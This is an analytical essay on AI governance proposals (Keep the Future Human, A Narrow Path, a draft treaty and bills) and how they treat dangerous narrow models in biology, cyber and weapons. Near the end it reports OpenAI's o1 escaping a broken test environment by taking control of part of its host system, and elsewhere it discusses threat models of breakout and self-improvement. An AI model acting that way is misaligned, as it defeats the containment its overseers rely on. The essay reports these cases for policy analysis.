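# How Proposals to Limit AI to Tools and Narrow Systems Treat Weapons, Cyber and Biology

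## Narrow AI, Tool AI and the ways to restrict them

Since 2024 several researchers, campaign groups and legislators have proposed that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of these proposals would still allow systems that do one job well or help a person do it. This division is easy to accept for a chess program but harder to accept for a model that designs proteins, a program that searches other people's software for flaws, or a drone that picks its own targets, because these systems can be narrow and still do a great deal of damage.

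### Kinds of AI system

A narrow AI system, such as a chess program, does a fixed, limited set of tasks that its developers designed and trained it to do. General-purpose AI does many kinds of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. ChatGPT, the most familiar example, can draft a letter and then fix a spreadsheet formula.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow from general AI partly by what people can predict. A chess program may find moves that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will only play chess. With a general system, the range of tasks, the behaviour and the results can all surprise the people who trained it. Narrowness limits a system's subject but not the consequences of its results. A narrow biology system could produce an unforeseen molecule, which could have far more serious consequences than an unforeseen chess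 move.

An AI product may be narrow only in how it is sold. A company may sell a language model only as a coding assistant, even though the model learned from text on every subject. Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and their colleagues studied why narrow AI is so hard to build. According to a summary from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, developers who want a model that excels at one complex skill have to train one that absorbs nearly everything. The summary's example is a coding assistant that also knows how to synthesise dangerous chemicals.

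Systems also differ in how much they act on their own. A passive system, such as a navigation app that suggests a route to a driver, supplies information and can do little without direct human involvement. An agent takes actions itself, like a self-driving car or an assistant program that buys a ticket on an airline's website. The less supervision an agent needs, the more autonomy it has. Narrowness doesn't determine whether a system is passive or an agent, since a self-driving car is a narrow agent and a plain chatbot is general but mostly passive.

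Tool AI is the broadest of these terms. It covers AI that stays under human control, either because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and superhuman intelligence, or because its developers can show that people control it. A coding assistant that proposes lines for a programmer to accept or reject is Tool AI. So is a very knowledgeable general system that only answers questions, so a tool need not be narrow. Aguirre does not claim that tools are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

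### The common idea, and the difficulty with it

Most of the proposals see the gravest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and superhuman intelligence. A system that lacks any one of these is easier to contain. One that excels in a single field cannot apply its ability elsewhere, and one that only answers questions depends on somebody to act on the answers. A general, autonomous system of modest ability makes mistakes that people can catch. Aguirre makes the combination an explicit test and bases his rules for liability and regulation on it. Legislators have tended to define their target by breadth of ability or by the power to override human authorities, but the result looks similar for most narrow systems, which may go ahead because they lack one of the dangerous properties.

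(The ingredients are not fully independent. Aguirre himself warns that pushing hard on one of them tends to raise the others.)

The test rests on a ranking of risks, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team states openly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count large cyberattacks and novel biological weapons among the risks of AI as an increasingly capable tool. They think such misuse could cause unprecedented catastrophes that humanity would probably survive. Systems that do not remain passive tools are worse, in their view, because people might never regain control. Anyone who accepts that ranking has a reason to deal with superintelligence first and the protein model later, but the ranking does not imply that the protein model is harmless.

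Autonomy, generality and intelligence mostly affect whether people can keep control of a system, and have much less bearing on what those people will do with it. A tool's passivity doesn't protect us from someone who wants to carry out the harmful step, such as a would-be poisoner. Aguirre recognizes this problem with chemical weapons. Today a malicious person needs the money to hire a team of chemists and must then persuade them to do something plainly criminal, but a capable and obedient AI tool could remove both obstacles. He proposes better safeguards, responsible control of access, and strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public.

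The three domains pose different problems for the test. A biological design model, meaning a narrow model that predicts or generates proteins, genomes or similar molecules, might do harm through knowledge alone. A hacking program has to find a flaw and usually exploit it too, which requires some autonomy. A weapon that selects targets may be highly autonomous but have no other skill.

### Liability, licensing, prohibition and design

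Liability applies after someone has suffered a loss, when a court decides who pays. Fault-based liability requires the injured person to prove carelessness or intent, while strict liability makes the responsible party pay even if no one was careless. English law allows both, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which reports on the work of a UK legal taskforce. A doctor who uses AI without reasonable skill and care might be liable for that fault, and product liability rules might impose strict liability for harm from AI.

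Those who want strict liability for powerful AI argue that fault would be too hard to trace, because many parties contribute to a system and none of them fully understands how it works. Aguirre notes that strict liability already applies to the transport of hazardous materials, including explosives, poisons and infectious agents. A legislature can soften the rule with a safe harbour, which exempts developers from strict liability if they meet a certain condition. One such condition could be proof that a system is narrow.

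The prospect of a lawsuit also deters people, at least those who expect the courts to find them and who have something to lose. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and Aguirre concedes that liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public. He would let judges order a halt to dangerous activity before it does any damage.

Under a licensing regime, a developer must obtain official permission before training or deploying an AI system, and officials can refuse it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of such a regime in the United States, lists the Federal Aviation Administration as one existing model. According to the study, the regime would probably face challenges under the First Amendment and administrative law, and the government would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest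 in their AI models.

The applicant usually submits a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the procedure described in *Safety Cases* (2024), developers specify the outcomes they must avoid and break the system into parts. They argue that the parts are unlikely to cause those outcomes, then do the same for interactions between the parts. A flow chart links each claim to the ones that support it, and the developers may attach a probability to each claim. A safety case can also support a claim to a safe harbour.

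The protection a safety case offers depends largely on which outcomes it must address. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, describes safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". This reads most naturally as an assurance about how the system itself will behave. It is less clear whether it also covers a person who misuses an obedient system.

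A prohibition bars everyone from building a system, whatever documentation they submit. It needs a precise definition of what is banned and a way to detect violations. A purely national ban also encourages developers to move abroad. Scher and colleagues say that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they support one on superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous. Anyone who makes this argument has a strong reason to keep the banned category small, which would likely leave a hazardous narrow system outside it. A licensing office has more room to examine such a system on its merits.

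Technical design places the restriction inside the system. Engineers can leave out the ability to act, or add a guardrail, a separate system that checks a query, answer or action and blocks it when the estimated probability of harm is too high. They can also try to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a human can always shut it down. Aguirre says that this works today for quite short programs and simple properties. Design restrictions are less reliable in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. He advises regulators to assume that users will remove any guardrail they can. A safe design also doesn't protect anyone from developers who choose a different one, so people who rely on design may still need a law to make others adopt it.

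### Compute thresholds

A licence or a prohibition needs a trigger that officials can check. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. (FLOP/s is a different quantity, the speed at which chips calculate.) A training run of 10^25 FLOP involves ten trillion trillion operations, and OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly twice that. Regulators can hope to verify training compute because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them.

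The proposed limits on training compute differ widely. ControlAI would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training above 10^24 FLOP and have officials approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below ControlAI's limit but above the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Scher and colleagues suggest erring on the low side because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities.

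Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and compute becomes a less reliable proxy over time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for other systems, about a hundredth of the original compute would give the same performance after five years.

Even before they decay, compute thresholds can miss narrow systems. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or some 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is one-fiftieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. A biological design model trained with that much compute would fall below all of these limits, whatever it could do. Other programs may be much larger, but a threshold high enough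 to exempt ordinary research seems likely to miss some models that a biosecurity official would want to see.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for triggers based on the developer rather than the model, such as a company's annual spending on AI research or compute. That may suit the largest AI companies better, but a small laboratory with one hazardous narrow model would escape a spending threshold about as easily as a compute threshold.

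### The proposals

The proposals range from finished engineering ideas to bills with criminal penalties. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) is a policy plan against extinction risk. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* presents that plan as the organisation's own groundwork, which it followed with policy briefs for individual countries and draft bills. The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought one of these drafts, described in ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, to the British parliament. Three of the entries below therefore come from one group, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have their own bill, summarised on one page in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

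Two entries are technical designs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes the first, K. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, as a collection of powerful but narrow AIs that are easier to control individually but may together act as a general intelligence. The second, Scientist AI, is a design from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world without acting in it.

| Proposal | Author or sponsor | Date | Kind of document |
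|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | K. Eric Drexler | 2019 | Technical report |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues | October 2024 | Policy plan |
| Scientist AI | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues | 2025 | Technical paper |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Essay |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Draft treaty with commentary |
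| *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* | ControlAI | Undated | Policy brief |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | ControlAI; Alex Sobel MP | September 2026 | UK private member's bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | September 2026 | US bill |

None of these is law, and neither bill looks likely to become law soon. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not support Sobel's bill but has not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. The American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

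### Three kinds of silence

When a proposal has no rule for a dangerous narrow system, it may exempt the system, leave it to existing law, or not mention it at all. Scher and colleagues exempt small models by requiring no approval or monitoring for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Aguirre leaves the self-driving car under today's regulation, with no extra liability. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar names unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities that a new agency would have removed from AI systems, but does not mention biology.

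An exemption is a decision that a developer can cite. When a proposal relies on existing law, its effect depends on what that law covers. Governments have long regulated cars, but a law against making biological weapons may not cover software that helps design them. Readers can infer very little from an omission, since the system may have seemed harmless or a matter for another law, or the paper may have lacked space to discuss it.

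## Keep the Future Human: strict liability, risk tiers and a footnote on virology

The scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) grew out of an earlier proposal to limit computing power. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) called such limits the first and foundational step against superhuman general AI. He accepted that governments would also need limits based on risk, but he expected these to be hard to define. The later essay keeps the limits on computation and adds strict liability and a licensing system with five risk tiers.

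Aguirre divides AI development into what governments must prohibit, mainly runaway superintelligence, and what they must manage, mainly powerful general systems. A narrow system with a dangerous subject is in neither group. This looks like a choice of scope, since he writes in *Chapter 8* that his measures are far from all that advanced AI will need and that their aim is to stop intelligence from running away. Still, his rules do classify narrow systems, with some odd results.

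### The compute caps

Governments would cap the total computation used to produce any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP/s. The first cap is about fifty times GPT-4's training compute, and Aguirre says nobody had trained a system that large when he wrote. Developers would have to report their totals to a regulator if they reached 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first as quarterly estimates. Aguirre estimates that about a hundred of Nvidia's newest chips, worth some $5 million, reach 10^18 FLOP/s.

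Aguirre counts all the computation that a model depends on, including the computation used to train earlier models. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes that of the large model it was built from. The same applies to a distilled model, which is a small model trained on a larger one's outputs. A virology assistant fine-tuned or distilled from a frontier language model would count as a very large system, while a virology model trained from scratch on genetic sequences would count as a small one, even if it were more dangerous.

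Keep the Future Human proposes to enforce the cap by controlling chips. The United States would first ask companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap. It would then require large clusters of chips to receive regular permission from a remote "governor", and negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. A new agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee these measures and could lower the cap if algorithms became more efficient.

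None of it would affect a model of AlphaFold's size, about one five-millionth of the cap. Aguirre acknowledges that a cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems" and relies on the rest of the scheme to address them.

### Strict liability and five ways out of it

Aguirre thinks governments could introduce liability faster than the other parts of his proposal, because developers are already liable for damage they cause and a legislature would only need to clarify the rules for the riskiest systems. The legislature would declare that creating or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous AI system is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. That would make it subject to strict liability, which he notes the law also applies to wild animals.

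The liability would also be joint and several, so all the parties responsible for a product would be liable and would have to settle among themselves who pays what. It would cover harm from a model's outputs as well as its actions, and would apply to those who create, provide or host the model, but not to end users.

Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would carry criminal penalties. Aguirre wants this because lawsuits take years and are likely to end in fines that a large AI company would hardly notice.

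A developer could get back to ordinary fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbours, which Aguirre defines as follows:

- **Small compute.** The developer trains and runs the model below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. That puts it at 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s at most.
- **Weak.** The system performs below human expert level at the tasks it is meant for.
- **Narrow.** It has a fixed and quite limited scope, and its developers designed and trained it specifically for that.
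- **Passive.** It can do very little without direct human involvement and control, even after modest modification.
- **Guaranteed.** The developer can prove that it is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

In the tier for systems that use little compute, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the training compute and the maximum running speed. The other four tiers require a safety case approved by an agency or an agency-credentialed auditor. Groups of companies would work out the exact definitions with NGOs and government bodies.

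These conditions are alternatives, so a dangerous narrow system needs to meet only one of them. A narrow, passive biology model with AlphaFold's training compute could claim three of the five. The easiest to claim is small compute, which requires no safety case. Only the guarantee requires anyone to estimate how much harm the system might do, and a developer can avoid making that estimate by claiming another condition.

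Aguirre has good reason to propose lower liability for narrow systems, because he wants companies to move away from autonomous general AI. If a narrow biology model carried the same liability as a general agent, a company would have less reason to build the narrow one. But the reduction is the same for every narrow system, whether it helps design a vaccine by predicting how proteins fold or plays chess.

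### The risk tiers

The licensing system uses the same three properties in a different way. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, is competent at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks.

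The number of strong properties determines the tier. Aguirre sorts his examples by property, not tier, so the last column below is an inference from his definitions.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment | Examples that seem to belong here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing | Siri |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; potentially a safety case that national authorities approve | AlphaFold (intelligence); GPT-4 (generality); a self-driving car or trading bot below expert level (autonomy) |
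| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, and independent audits, both with national approval | DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and OpenAI's o3 (generality and intelligence); a self-driving car or trading bot at expert level (autonomy and intelligence) |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and required features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove and robustness to malicious use | None given |
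| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms | None given |

The audits in RT-2 would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Testers would work both from the outside, as a user might, and with access to the system's internal workings.

### Where the two halves disagree

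A program that can find flaws in other people's software and break in through them as well as a human expert, without supervision, is strong in autonomy and intelligence, so it belongs in RT-2. Its developer has to register before training, submit a safety case and let auditors test the program. But the program is also narrow, so the developer can claim the liability safe harbour and pay only if someone proves carelessness.

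The developer would probably end up writing two safety cases: one for the safe harbour, arguing that the program does nothing except break into computers, and one for RT-2, arguing that breaking into computers is unlikely to cause major harm. The first argument may be quite easy to make even when the second has little chance of succeeding.

This split is defensible because liability and licensing serve different purposes. A government might reasonably want to inspect a system in advance without making its owner liable for every accident, just as a carmaker needs approval for a model but isn't automatically liable for every crash. But Aguirre wants liability first, as a quick measure while regulators get ready, and he points out that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. During a wait like that, the hacking program would have its safe harbour without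 being audited.

The gap should narrow once regulation is in place. Aguirre says that following the regulation can then become the safe harbour, and that narrowness, weakness or low autonomy would lead to lighter regulation. A developer who skipped the RT-2 audits would presumably lose the protection. But this would help with hazardous narrow systems only if the regulation put them in a suitable tier.

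A passive narrow model that knows viruses as well as an expert virologist but can only answer questions would fall in RT-1, because it is strong in intelligence alone. Its developer could train it without telling anybody. Before deployment, the authorities would consider its risk and use, but the table says only that they would "potentially" require a safety case. A strict regulator could therefore demand one, while a regulator with little money or interest could choose not to.

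Now suppose a general chatbot has the same knowledge of viruses and is just as passive, but is also expert in law, chemistry and much else. Because it is strong in both generality and intelligence, it falls in RT-2, with registration, audits and a compulsory safety case. Its knowledge of law makes little difference to someone who wants help with a virus, yet that knowledge puts it in a higher tier than the specialist model.

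(The ranking makes more sense if one worries mainly about losing control, since a general system is easier to turn into an agent that can cope with unfamiliar situations.)

### Footnote 122

Aguirre addresses the problem with specialist models in footnote 122, on the licensing system. His scheme bases scrutiny on general capability, but he says some especially risky uses should trigger more scrutiny. His example is an expert virology system, which "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". He adds that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, had some of this structure for biological capabilities.

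*Keep the Future Human* concedes quite a lot here. Its tiers measure danger by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the virology system is high in only one of these, but it would still move to a higher tier because of its subject matter. Subject matter is therefore a fourth factor, and it can outweigh the other three. The phrase "risk and use" in RT-1 already lets officials consider subject matter before deployment, but a higher tier would also give the developer duties before training.

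He doesn't say which tier he has in mind. The most natural reading is probably RT-2, one step up, which would treat the specialist model the same as the chatbot. There is also a case for RT-3, the only tier where he lists robustness to malicious use as a requirement. But RT-3 also requires a kill switch and alignment with human values, and it is hard to see what either would mean for a program that takes in one genetic sequence and returns another. A regulator might do better to start from RT-2 and add a duty to prevent misuse.

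It is also unclear how officials would recognise a virology system. Aguirre writes of risky "use cases", but a developer has to know the tier before training begins, when there are no users. A model trained on all kinds of proteins might be a virology system for one customer and an enzyme tool for another. Officials could look at the training data, the developer's declared purpose or test results, but each can mislead them or be unavailable. A developer can declare a harmless purpose, for instance, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The most workable rule is perhaps to require registration for anything trained on data about dangerous viruses and to settle the final tier after testing.

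The words "for example" suggest that virology isn't the only such subject. Chemical weapons are an obvious candidate, since Aguirre worries about them elsewhere in the essay. A passive program that finds software flaws for its user to exploit might be another, because it would fall in RT-1 like the virology model. Aguirre doesn't list the subjects or give a principle for choosing them. He says only one thing about weapons themselves, which is that any AI inside them must be trustworthy and secure.

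The footnote belongs to the licensing system and does not change the safe harbours from liability. Read literally, then, the proposal would move the virology model up a tier but still exempt it from strict liability, because the model is narrow, passive and probably uses little compute. The higher tier will matter for liability once compliance with regulation becomes the safe harbour, but that depends on regulation that does not exist yet.

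The footnote has not since become a rule. It was unchanged on Aguirre's website in April 2026, and the appendixes with the safe harbours and the tiers still had their original wording in June 2026. He has since published another essay, *Control Inversion*, but according to its subtitle it argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it", which is a very different problem from that of the virology model.

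### Hazardous materials and forbidden systems

The precedent that Aguirre cites for strict liability, the transport of hazardous materials, fits his safe harbours badly.

A gasoline tanker has a single purpose and does nothing without a driver, so it is narrow and passive in the terms used in *Keep the Future Human*. Its owner is still strictly liable because its cargo is dangerous. If lawmakers applied the same reasoning to AI, they would look first at a system's subject matter. An expert virology model would be among the first systems to carry strict liability, perhaps ahead of a general assistant that books flights.

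Unlike gasoline, which can catch fire by accident, a virology model has no effect on the world until somebody asks it a question and acts on the answer. Strict liability for cargo deals with accidents, but the main worry about the model is that someone will use it to commit a crime. The comparison with wild animals suits Aguirre's purpose better. A tiger's owner is liable because the animal acts on its own and nobody can fully predict it, which is also what Aguirre fears from autonomous general AI. He adopted strict liability for systems that are hard to control, as the tiger precedent supports, but not for systems with dangerous contents, which the tanker precedent would support.

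Aguirre goes further than liability, writing that it would be wise to forbid AI development that is intrinsically dangerous. He lists self-replicating and evolving systems, systems designed to escape enclosure, systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and "deliberately deceptive and malicious AI". A hacking program that copies itself from one computer to the next would be on this list, however narrow its abilities.

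A biological design model would usually not be on the list. It doesn't replicate, escape or improve itself, and its makers generally have no malicious purpose. A model trained specifically to design weapons could be called malicious, but a vaccine laboratory might innocently train one with much the same abilities. The list ends with "etc.", so Aguirre may well have accepted additions, but the items he named are mostly about losing control of a machine, and only malice comes close to misuse.

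### Chemical weapons and public release

Aguirre discusses misuse most fully in Chapter 9 of *Keep the Future Human*, where he considers a would-be poisoner with an obedient tool. He is fairly optimistic, writing that improvements on current methods "may well suffice" provided people manage access responsibly.

The current method Aguirre means is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests this way. Aguirre thinks it works surprisingly well, though he admits users can get around it with modest effort. He calls today's models something of a sweet spot, because they are smart enough to understand what people want but not smart enough to plan elaborate deceptions.

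This argument is about language models and doesn't apply to most narrow models. A chatbot can refuse to help a poisoner because it can interpret the request. A model that predicts a molecule's toxicity receives only the molecule, and a poisoner may enter the same one as a drug company that wants to avoid toxic compounds. Training the model to refuse would help little, so its developer would have to rely on controlling who can use it.

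Aguirre wants restrictions on release because access controls fail once a model is public. He compares them to existing restrictions on details of nuclear and explosive technology. Open-weight models would not be exempt from the safety criteria. He also wants regulators to assume that closed models will spread, unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

Aguirre also writes that any level of AI capability is likely to proliferate in the long run, because it is software and it is useful. He thinks society will need robust defences, and until it has them he wants to be very measured about what gets out. Restrictions on release would therefore mostly delay proliferation while society builds those defences.

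The appendixes contain no separate rule on release, so any restrictions would have to come through the tiers. For a narrow passive model, the relevant tier is RT-1, with its qualifier "potentially". It is unclear whether posting model weights on a website, or a laboratory's in-house use of its own model, counts as deployment. Aguirre himself also warns against developing systems first and deciding afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe, because someone may leak or steal them in the meantime. If he is right, a virology model needs attention before training, which RT-1 does not provide.

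The safe harbours address modification only by requiring that a system remain passive "even under modest modification". A developer therefore can't claim passivity for an open-weight chatbot that any programmer could turn into an agent. The definition of narrowness has no such clause. Somebody could download a general protein model and train it further on dangerous viruses, and under that definition it would be as narrow as before.

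### Liability for deliberate misuse

Removing the safe harbours and making the developer of a virology model strictly liable would have some advantages. Victims wouldn't have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is very hard to show about a new kind of product. Companies would bear the risk they create, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to check its customers and keep good records. Regulators wouldn't need to understand the technology better than the developer does. Aguirre also hopes that the prospect of liability will lead companies not to build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

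All of this works by making the developer expect to pay for harm, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss from a catastrophe is small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory is worth $50 million, and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of someone using its model to start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $100 million a year. The laboratory's expected loss is 1/10,000 of $50 million, or $5,000 a year, so a purely selfish laboratory would spend no more than that to remove the risk.

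Joint and several liability improves this somewhat by bringing in richer parties, such as the company that hosts the model. Compulsory insurance would also help, because an insurer has reason to inspect the laboratory, but insurers have limited funds too, and Aguirre does not propose it. Criminal penalties for executives are more promising, since prison deters even people with no money. But in his scheme those penalties require gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so they would not apply to a director who took ordinary precautions that turned out to be inadequate.

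Even under strict liability, victims also have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm. After an epidemic, investigators would need to establish that somebody had engineered the virus, identify that person, and show that they had used this model rather than another model or a textbook. A company that hosts its model might have records of the queries, but there may be none if the culprit ran an open-weight model on a private computer. Joint and several liability helps victims only once they have identified at least one responsible party.

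A criminal's misuse of a model also complicates the case against its developer. Courts in common-law countries often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm. They are less willing to do so when the crime was exactly the danger the defendant should have guarded against, and a good lawyer would argue this about a virology model. Aguirre's rule helps the case because it covers harm from a model's outputs, which could include a recipe that a criminal follows. A legislature could make this clearer by stating that a user's crime is no defence.

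That may be unfair. The developer of a widely used protein model would be paying for a murder that it did not want and perhaps could not have prevented, and a university might stop publishing such models. For most narrow tools, fault-based liability seems the better rule, because developers would be liable only if they failed to take sensible precautions against a foreseeable misuse. But nobody has yet settled which precautions are sensible for a biological model. Until courts or standards bodies do so, developers will have little guidance under a fault rule, and victims will have little chance of compensation.

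Strict liability doesn't apply to end users. Even if it did, someone prepared to start an epidemic would be unlikely to worry about a lawsuit.

These objections are weaker for smaller harms. If a criminal uses a hacking program to steal $2 million from a bank, the program's developer may well be able to pay, and the bank may have good evidence of how the theft happened. Liability could help in such a case, though it helps least with the harms that most worry people.

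### Regulation and injunctions

Aguirre accepts much of this. As his concession about large-scale risks implies, he never meant liability to carry the whole scheme, and he wants regulation wherever deterrence is insufficient. His models are the American agencies for aviation and medicines, which he considers imperfect but absolutely vital to their industries. The new regulator would need a comprehensive method for assessing risk, independent auditors, and the power to refuse a licence. (He would also endorse ControlAI's more centralised plan, but thinks it would take more political will than his own.)

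Until a regulator is ready, he proposes using injunctions, which are judges' orders to halt an activity. The chapter describes them as a remedy for activities "clearly in the danger zone", which suggests systems that are strong in all three properties. The appendix's broader wording covers any AI system with a high risk of public harm, and under it a court could stop work on a virology model, whatever its tier.

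However, the court would first have to learn of the model from a whistleblower, a publication or a boast. Developers in RT-1 don't register before training, and a small model uses far less compute than the reporting threshold. If the developer has already published the weights, an injunction can stop the developer but not the people who have downloaded them.

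## A Narrow Path: ControlAI's prohibitions and licences

Under Aguirre's scheme, a judge can halt work on a virology model only after somebody has started it and somebody else has reported it. *A Narrow Path* instead starts with rules about what nobody may build. Aguirre, who would endorse this more centralised plan as well as his own, says it relies more on prohibition. The two plans agree about superintelligence but not about dangerous narrow models. Aguirre would let a developer train a virology model without telling anyone, whereas one of ControlAI's rules could be read as forbidding the developer to build it.

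ControlAI has set out its rules in several documents. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the plan at length in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded. The later briefs propose a national regulator with some of the plan's powers. One is for the United States, one is for the United Kingdom, and a country-neutral version gives the regulator much the same mandate. The American and British versions share most of their wording but differ on cyber, soldiers and the rules for particular sectors.

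### Three phases, with loss of control first

Miotti and colleagues assume that AI could cause human extinction and ask what response would solve that problem for at least 20 years. Their answer has three phases:

- Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.
- Phase 1, Stability, adds an international system, modelled on nuclear oversight, so that rivalry between countries or a rogue developer does not undo the first phase.
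- Phase 2, Flourishing, would use a better science of intelligence to build "transformative AI" that remains a tool.

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20-year figure is partly meant to make the authors check whether their combined measures would hold off superintelligence for that long. He estimates that superintelligence could otherwise arrive within three to fifteen years, and he thinks governments need most of two decades to build new institutions.

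Miotti puts loss of control first because an autonomous AI takes actions and can anticipate what its overseers will do. He thinks this makes it closer to a hostile foreign force than to a weapon. A nuclear weapon sits in its silo until a person misuses it or has an accident. He says that if companies were building only chatbots, there would be some things to worry about, but not on this scale. He also argues that an AI that can improve itself or escape its environment makes every other safeguard worthless.

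This is a good argument for dealing with escape and self-improvement early. It has little bearing on a protein model, which cannot escape or rewrite the rules that apply to it. Phase 0 is supposed to last two decades, so a danger that its rules don't cover could go unregulated for a long time unless another law does.

ControlAI expects a great deal from the AI that remains legal. Its US brief credits specialised AI with economic growth, simpler public services and innovation. Miotti goes further in the interview, saying that even without superintelligence the vast majority of labour would be automated at current rates, and that work and education would look completely different within five to ten years. These are forecasts, and ControlAI gives no evidence for them in the brief. They support the argument that society would lose less from a ban on superintelligence than its opponents fear.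 ControlAI contrasts useful specialised systems with dangerous superintelligent ones, but does not discuss specialised systems that are dangerous.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and escape

Phase 0 rests on four conditions, which reappear in the briefs as four prohibitions.

Under the superintelligence ban in ControlAI's UK brief, AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". The word "general" exempts narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than any person but can't do anything else. The ban is hard to apply in borderline cases because, as Miotti admits, nobody has a proper measure of intelligence. He compares this to the study of heat before anyone had a clear measure of temperature. For now he would use computing power as the main proxy. The briefs add "general intelligence benchmarks", on which a virology model would presumably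 do very badly.

Programmers use software to improve software all the time, so *A Narrow Path* needed a narrower target for its ban on AI that improves AI. It coined the term "found systems" for systems that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them themselves. Nobody wrote the numbers inside ChatGPT, for example; an automatic procedure adjusted them until the answers were good. The plan would prohibit found systems from improving other found systems. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, and handwritten code could still optimise other handwritten code. Miotti would also allow AI that transcribes a developers' meeting or helps Nvidia design chips, and he leaves the cases in between to the courts.

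The ban is broader in the briefs. ControlAI would bar any AI system from helping to build or improve another, and it singles out systems "not directly written by humans". These found systems are therefore the main target, but apparently not the only one.

Neither version of the ban separates narrow systems from general ones. Protein models and ChatGPT are both found systems. If a laboratory used one protein model's predictions to train another, a found system would have helped to improve a found system, and the laboratory might need legal advice even if both models only helped to make better detergents. A laboratory that trained a model on ordinary experimental data about dangerous viruses would not have this problem. Miotti would probably leave the detergent case to the courts, and his concern about improvement at machine speed hardly applies to it. Still, the ban does not help officials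 find dangerous narrow models.

The ban on breakout covers systems that escape the virtual or physical environment in which their developers placed them. Miotti's example comes from 2024, when OpenAI tested its o1 model on a computer security puzzle that turned out to be broken. The model gained control of part of the surrounding system, started a fresh copy of the environment and solved the puzzle there. It didn't leave the server, so people can dispute whether this was an escape. Miotti wants outside inspectors to settle such disputes, with the burden of proof on the company. A developer that discovers that its model can break out must remove or constrain that ability, or give up the model if it can do neither.

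### Unbounded systems and capabilities of concern

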